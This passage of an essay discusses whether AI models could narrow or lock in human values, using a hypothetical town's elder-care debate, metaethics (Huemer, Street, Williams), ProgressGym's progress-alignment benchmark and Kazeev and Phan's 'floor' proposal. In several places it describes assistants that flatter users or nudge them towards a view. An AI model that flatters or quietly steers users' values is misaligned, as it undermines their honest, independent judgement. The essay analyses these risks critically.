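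The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effect was mostly short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when a strike won them limits on how studios could use AI. It worked because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers and governments no longer need most people, so striking would achieve much less. Reactance is also limited, because people resist pressure only when they notice it, and an assistant that seems to fit its user perfectly may not feel like pressure. Organised resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while the people who object still do work that others depend on.

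## Whether a change of values can be an improvement

Making narrowed values permanent would matter only if people could otherwise have had better ones. Suppose that a century from now every family in the town pays for its parents' care, nobody can imagine doing anything else, and everyone is content, including the parents. Philosophers disagree about whether such a town could have lost anything, because they disagree about what makes one set of values better than another.

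### Moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists think that some claims about right and wrong are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, and that values improve as they get closer to these truths. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006), a critique of realism, stresses that such truths would have to hold even if people would reject them after reflection. So if daughters have no greater duty to nurse their parents than sons do, this was already true when the whole town believed otherwise.

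In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, Huemer (2016) looks to history for evidence of such improvement. He defines liberalism broadly, as recognising that people are moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, but for most of history few people were. Medieval governments executed people for stealing cabbages or talking back to their parents. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has now outlawed slavery, and women can vote in places where men once thought them too inferior to vote.

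Huemer thinks the best explanation for why values have moved in one direction across so much of the world is that liberal values are correct and people have slowly been finding this out. Sceptics say that emotions, culture and genes produce moral beliefs, but he thinks these causes can't explain the shared direction. He accepts that most moral beliefs may not be knowledge, and claims only that people can sometimes grasp moral truths by reason, much as they grasp mathematical truths. A society might need centuries to accumulate a few of them.

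The argument is much stronger if societies reached liberal values independently, because rich and powerful countries can spread their values whether or not those values are true. Huemer charts when 49 countries abolished slavery. If each had decided separately, with an even chance of abolishing it, the chance that all 49 would do so would have been about 1 in 560 trillion. If the other 48 had followed the first, it would have been 1 in 2. Brown's account of Britain's influence suggests that the number of independent decisions was probably much closer to a handful than to 49.

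Some of the evidence is also more about conduct than belief. Better policing may partly explain the fall in murder, and Huemer accepts that many factors could have contributed. National values have also diverged since 1981, which complicates the trend. He could reply that forty years is a short time and that some countries are moving faster than others.

### The evolutionary challenge

Street argues that realists can't explain why human values would be anywhere near the truth. She points to judgements that people make in very different times and cultures, for example that helping a family member is worth doing, that people owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated you well deserves the same in return. Hardly anyone believes the opposite. Creatures that attacked their own young or punished those who helped them would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees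 also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them. The town's belief that children owe something to the parents who raised them seems to have the same evolutionary origin.

Realists then have to say how this history relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, evolution has shaped people's values without regard to moral truth, and they would need great luck to arrive at it. If there is one, realists might say that ancestors who could see moral truths had more surviving children. Street thinks it is simpler to say that certain judgements led people to behave in ways that left more offspring, whether or not the judgements were true. She admits that her account of evolution is partly speculative, and she doesn't deny that culture and reasoning have also shaped values.

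Realists have answered in different ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that evolution could have led people to track moral facts, and that the three main objections to this idea fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that evolution gives realists no new reason to worry in either of two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution led people to the truth by making them think so. If that is false, people are badly mistaken about something basic, and realists should accept that. But this argument doesn't help anyone work out which case they are in.

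Huemer's history supports realism more strongly, because the idea that strangers matter equally conflicts with the preference for kin that Street describes, and it spread too quickly for genetic change to explain. But this doesn't show that people perceived an independent truth, because they may have noticed instead that their reasons for objecting to cruelty to their own children also applied to other people's children. A critic of realism can accept that explanation and still call the change progress.

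For a realist, narrowing is bad because it makes errors harder to find. Suppose 101 residents of a town each judge a moral question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all take their answer from one assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each resident with only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time, and the residents would do better to rely on the assistant. So realists who defend variety as a way of finding the truth also need to answer Street's argument.

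Contentment doesn't affect this kind of loss, because people who are wrong about what children owe their parents are still wrong when they are happy. If paid care happens to be right, people in the future town have lost less, but they may no longer be able to tell when a change in circumstances makes it wrong.

### What people would accept on reflection

Constructivists think that moral truth depends on people's own standpoints, but not simply on what they believe now. In a version that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does after reaching reflective equilibrium. Reflective equilibrium is the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. She can therefore have a reason without knowing it, and can be wrong about what she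 ought to do.

The son who believed that only daughters should do the nursing was wrong in this sense, because the belief did not fit his other values. Dropping it was an improvement by a standard he already held. A constructivist can explain much of Huemer's trend in the same way, since many people in the eighteenth century disliked slavery even while they tolerated it.

Constructivists disagree about where reflection would lead. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, value their own humanity, and then everyone else's. If she is right, a thoughtful person can't end up content to own slaves. Street thinks reflection doesn't guarantee any particular values, because it has to start from whatever a person already values. In later work she accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people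 above all else would have reason to torture them. Many people consider this a decisive objection to her view. Street replies that nobody remotely like this exists, and that real people share enough starting points for moral argument to work.

On this view, narrowing deprives people of what they need to reflect on their values. A woman can't test her belief about filial duty against an objection she never hears or an arrangement she never sees. Her contentment doesn't show that she has lost nothing, because it might not survive a conversation with a woman from another family. If everyone in the future town would drop their view after hearing what families used to do, they have lost something by their own standards without realising it.

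The answer is less clear if the town's assistants have shaped people's starting points as well as limiting what they hear. Suppose residents grow up with such a weak sense of family obligation that no amount of reflection would make them doubt paid care. A constructivist like Street can't say that they are mistaken. She could say that people alive today would lose something if an assistant changed them in this way, since their present values give them reasons to resist it. But the children of the future town never had those values. Korsgaard could still criticise the town, but only if its residents failed to respect one another's humanity, and paying for a good care home isn't obviously such a failure.

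### Better only by later lights

Subjectivists think that moral judgements express or report people's attitudes, and relativists think that they are true only relative to the standards of some society. On either view, a later generation that sees progress is applying its own standards, and the earlier generation would have seen the same change as a decline. For example, slaveholders in 1780 would not have considered the abolition of slavery over the next century an improvement.

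The British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted part of this and rejected the rest. In *Morality* (1972) he attacked the popular view that "right" just means "right for a given society", and that people are therefore wrong to condemn other societies. The claim that condemning them is wrong is meant to apply to everyone, which the first half of the view rules out. He also distrusted the idea that relativism teaches tolerance. When two societies meet, their members have to decide how to treat each other, and telling them that each society is right by its own standards doesn't help them decide.

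In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that relativism makes more sense when applied to ways of life distant from our own. He called another way of life a real option for a group if they could live it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves, and could make sense of the change by comparing that life with their present one. Nobody today can become a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. People can imagine these lives and dislike them, but Williams thought that calling such an outlook right or wrong achieves very little when nobody has to choose whether to adopt it. He allowed a possible exception for judgements about justice, which may apply even to societies long gone.

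The future town might seem just as distant, but today's residents help decide whether it will exist, so they can ask what they want to pass on. Williams doubted that people had good reason to try to fix particular values in future societies. He did want to hand down free inquiry, and he admitted that this would favour some ways of life over others.

For a relativist, then, today's residents can regret narrowing if their values include curiosity or respect for independent minds. By the future town's standards, there is nothing to regret if everyone is content with their lives and outlook. A realist will see this as a reason to reject relativism. But relativism gives no more support to people who want to lock in present values, since those values look best only by present standards.

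Relativism has trouble with dissenters. If the majority's standards decide what is right, everyone who challenges them is wrong by definition, including the first abolitionists. A relativist can answer that a society's standards include principles it professes but doesn't follow, and that reformers can appeal to these. A narrowing of value formation would then matter within a generation, because fewer people would notice where their society fails to follow its own principles.

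### Whether reflection leads people to the same values

A realist who trusts people's reasoning would expect careful reflection to bring their values closer together. A constructivist would expect this only to the extent that people start with similar values, and a relativist might not expect it at all.

Some disagreements would certainly shrink. Two residents who disagree about home care may have different ideas of how lonely people are in care homes, and could find out by visiting a few. But suppose they agree that living with family would benefit a parent by 6 units and burden the child by 5, and differ only in how they weigh the two. One gives the parent's interests a weight of 0.6 and the child's 0.4, so home care comes out at $0.6 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1.6$. The other reverses the weights and gets $-0.6$. More facts won't resolve this disagreement. More thought might, depending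 on whether one of the weightings is a mistake.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people would converge on the right values by themselves. For that to happen, most of those with power would have to find the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, but someone can recognise a duty and still ignore it. If no moral truth exists apart from people's attitudes, there is even less reason to expect people who start with different views to end up with the same ones. They also warn against reading too much into present agreement. People with very different ultimate aims all want health, wealth and safety because these are useful for almost anything, and their differences may become much more visible once they have plenty of all three.

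MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in compromise, because groups that want different things can often trade so that each gets most of what it cares about, although threats could ruin such bargains. Narrowing would interfere with this too, because nobody will bargain for a view that hardly anyone still holds when the bargaining starts, even if it was the right one.

Agreement among people who all consult similar assistants would also be poor evidence that they had found the truth. A realist therefore has a particular reason to want some communities to form their values without the assistants, since their agreement would be better evidence.

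### Extrapolating moral progress

Some researchers want AI systems to help values change for the better instead of just trying not to interfere. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, call this progress alignment. They worry that a system trained on present-day preferences will reinforce the moral blind spots in them, and propose that systems learn from history how values have improved.

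The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and letters. For each of the nine centuries, they used it to train a set of language models to stand in for the people of that time. They put thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and views of the world to each model and summarise its answers as 19 numbers. They can then compare the values of any two models by measuring how similar their numbers are.

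An assistant passes through the centuries in order and faces three tasks. In the first, called following, it has to match the values of the current century. In the second, predicting, it sees only the past and present but scores higher the closer it comes to later values. In the third, co-evolving, it also influences the simulated people, whom the researchers train partly on the assistant's answers and partly on those of the next century's model. This task scores the people's values rather than the assistant's.

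The predicting and co-evolving tasks use the same rule. If $c_k$ is the similarity to century $k$, the score for one step is

$$\sum_m \max_{k \ge m} c_k.$$

For each century $m$, the rule takes the best match with that century or any later one, then adds up the results. With three centuries, values whose similarities to them are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, in order, score $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. Values with the same similarities in reverse order score $1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4$, so the rule rewards similarity to later centuries more than equal similarity to earlier ones.

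Qiu and colleagues tried a simple method that retrains the assistant on each century's preferences, and others that extend past trends. Suppose one century's model preferred the reply that children should take their parents in, counted as +1, and the next century's model preferred the opposite, counted as −1. A straight line through the two points gives −3 for the century after, so a method that extends this line trains the assistant on three copies of the newer preference. The table shows each method's best score across the variants they tested.

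| Method | Following (maximum 8) | Predicting (maximum 45) | Co-evolving (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| Extend a straight line one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extend a curve two centuries ahead | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The method that makes no predictions scored highest on the prediction task. Extrapolation helped under one of the two training procedures and scored slightly higher on the co-evolution task. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

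The historical models are also weak stand-ins for people of the past. Qiu and colleagues built them by further training a modern model on text that was almost entirely in English. When they asked the thirteenth-century model how God relates to the king, it began to explain what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds like a modern encyclopaedia. They acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Their printed procedure for co-evolving also omits part of the feedback loop, because in each century the assistant learns from the historical model and not from the simulated people it has already influenced.

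Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, later led *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which investigates whether the feedback loop exists rather than how to escape it. The broader aim of allowing for values that change has become common. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that mostly predates *ProgressGym* and defines alignment as a continuing process between people and machines. Tomašev and colleagues' model and Kanwal and Tran's constraints also allow values to change, but neither tries to work out from history how they should change next.

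### Whether the past was progress

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly neutral about values, because they don't decide in advance which direction counts as progress. But their scoring rule counts whatever values came later as better. In MacAskill's example of a world in which the Nazis had won, the same rule would reward an assistant for anticipating Nazi values.

Trends also reverse. By Qiu and colleagues' measure, religious content in the texts peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. Anyone who extended the earlier rise would have predicted a more religious eighteenth century. Important changes may not continue any earlier trend, since people sometimes invent moral ideas that previous generations lacked. Qiu and colleagues recognise this limit of extrapolation and suggest that AI systems might help with moral philosophy instead.

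Huemer's argument would be their best defence. If values have moved towards the truth for centuries, the trend is some guide to it. But the trend was a guide because people produced it by noticing suffering, arguing with their neighbours and abandoning what they could not defend. An assistant that predicts the next step and trains people to accept it gives them the conclusion without that process. People in the following century would then inherit a trend that the assistant had partly created.

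Defenders can also say that a rough guess about future values is better than freezing present ones, as training on current ratings tends to do. This is a fair reply for a town whose assistants hold everyone to their old views, but it is less reassuring about variety. If every assistant extends the same trend, residents will be less tied to their old views but may all come to hold the same new ones, and sooner.

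### Aspirations above a floor

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose training AI on what people aspire to rather than what their behaviour rewards. People say they want accurate and honest advice but give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan also think people's values often help keep bad institutions going. In surveys of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through connections was common. An assistant that adapted to this would help people find a well-connected relative to call, and make the practice harder to end.

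They propose a minimum standard that no local preference can override. It has four parts, none of which is a moral code in the usual sense. The system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. When it can't stay within those limits, it should refuse. An honest system may not deceive people even for their own good, so it couldn't exaggerate the misery of care homes to get a son to visit his father.

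Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want systems to adapt their language, their manners, and their advice on real conflicts of value where no outside test favours either side. They call advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age. The town's question about what children owe their parents therefore falls above the floor, and on such questions Kazeev and Phan want an assistant to present a range of reasonable views.

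This would help against flattery and falsehood, but a population's values could still narrow even if every assistant met the floor. Every assistant in the town could be accurate, honest, lawful and useful, and still describe paid care a little more warmly than the alternatives. Presenting a range of views would reduce the danger, but less so if every assistant presented the same range.

The floor also may not exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. They object to systems that would endorse beating children wherever most adults approve of it, but they also report that physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate system would tell parents about the harm this punishment does. But it couldn't conclude that the harm outweighs whatever parents hope to gain without a moral premise, and none of the four parts supplies one. The same is true of slavery in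 1780. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules apply predictably and without favouritism, and colonial courts could have applied a slave code that way. They note that unjust laws are a separate problem, but they mostly discuss laws that force a system to state falsehoods.

Someone also has to write the floor, and Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a particular tradition, which critics would call Western and post-Enlightenment. They answer that each part can be tested against something other than people's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules are applied predictably. They say views about gender roles have no such test, so a designer could only count how many people hold them. A moral realist would deny this, because moral realists think a claim about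 gender roles can be true or false regardless of how many people accept it. A relativist might agree about gender roles but ask why having an outside test should give accuracy priority over loyalty.

Their practical defence is better. Accurate information and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal, so people who otherwise disagree have reason to want them. This is also why they prefer a floor to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. That proposal depends on reflection leading people to compatible values, and nobody knows whether it would, whereas researchers can already test whether a system makes false statements.

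Kazeev and Phan point out that training on ratings also has authors, the raters the company happened to hire, and that hardly anyone outside the company can see or dispute their preferences. They propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it. In the town, a daughter who thought her assistant's advice rested on a bad principle would then have something specific to object to. She would still need someone at the company with the authority to change the principle, and an idea of what a better one might be, which she is more likely to have if some of her neighbours live by one.
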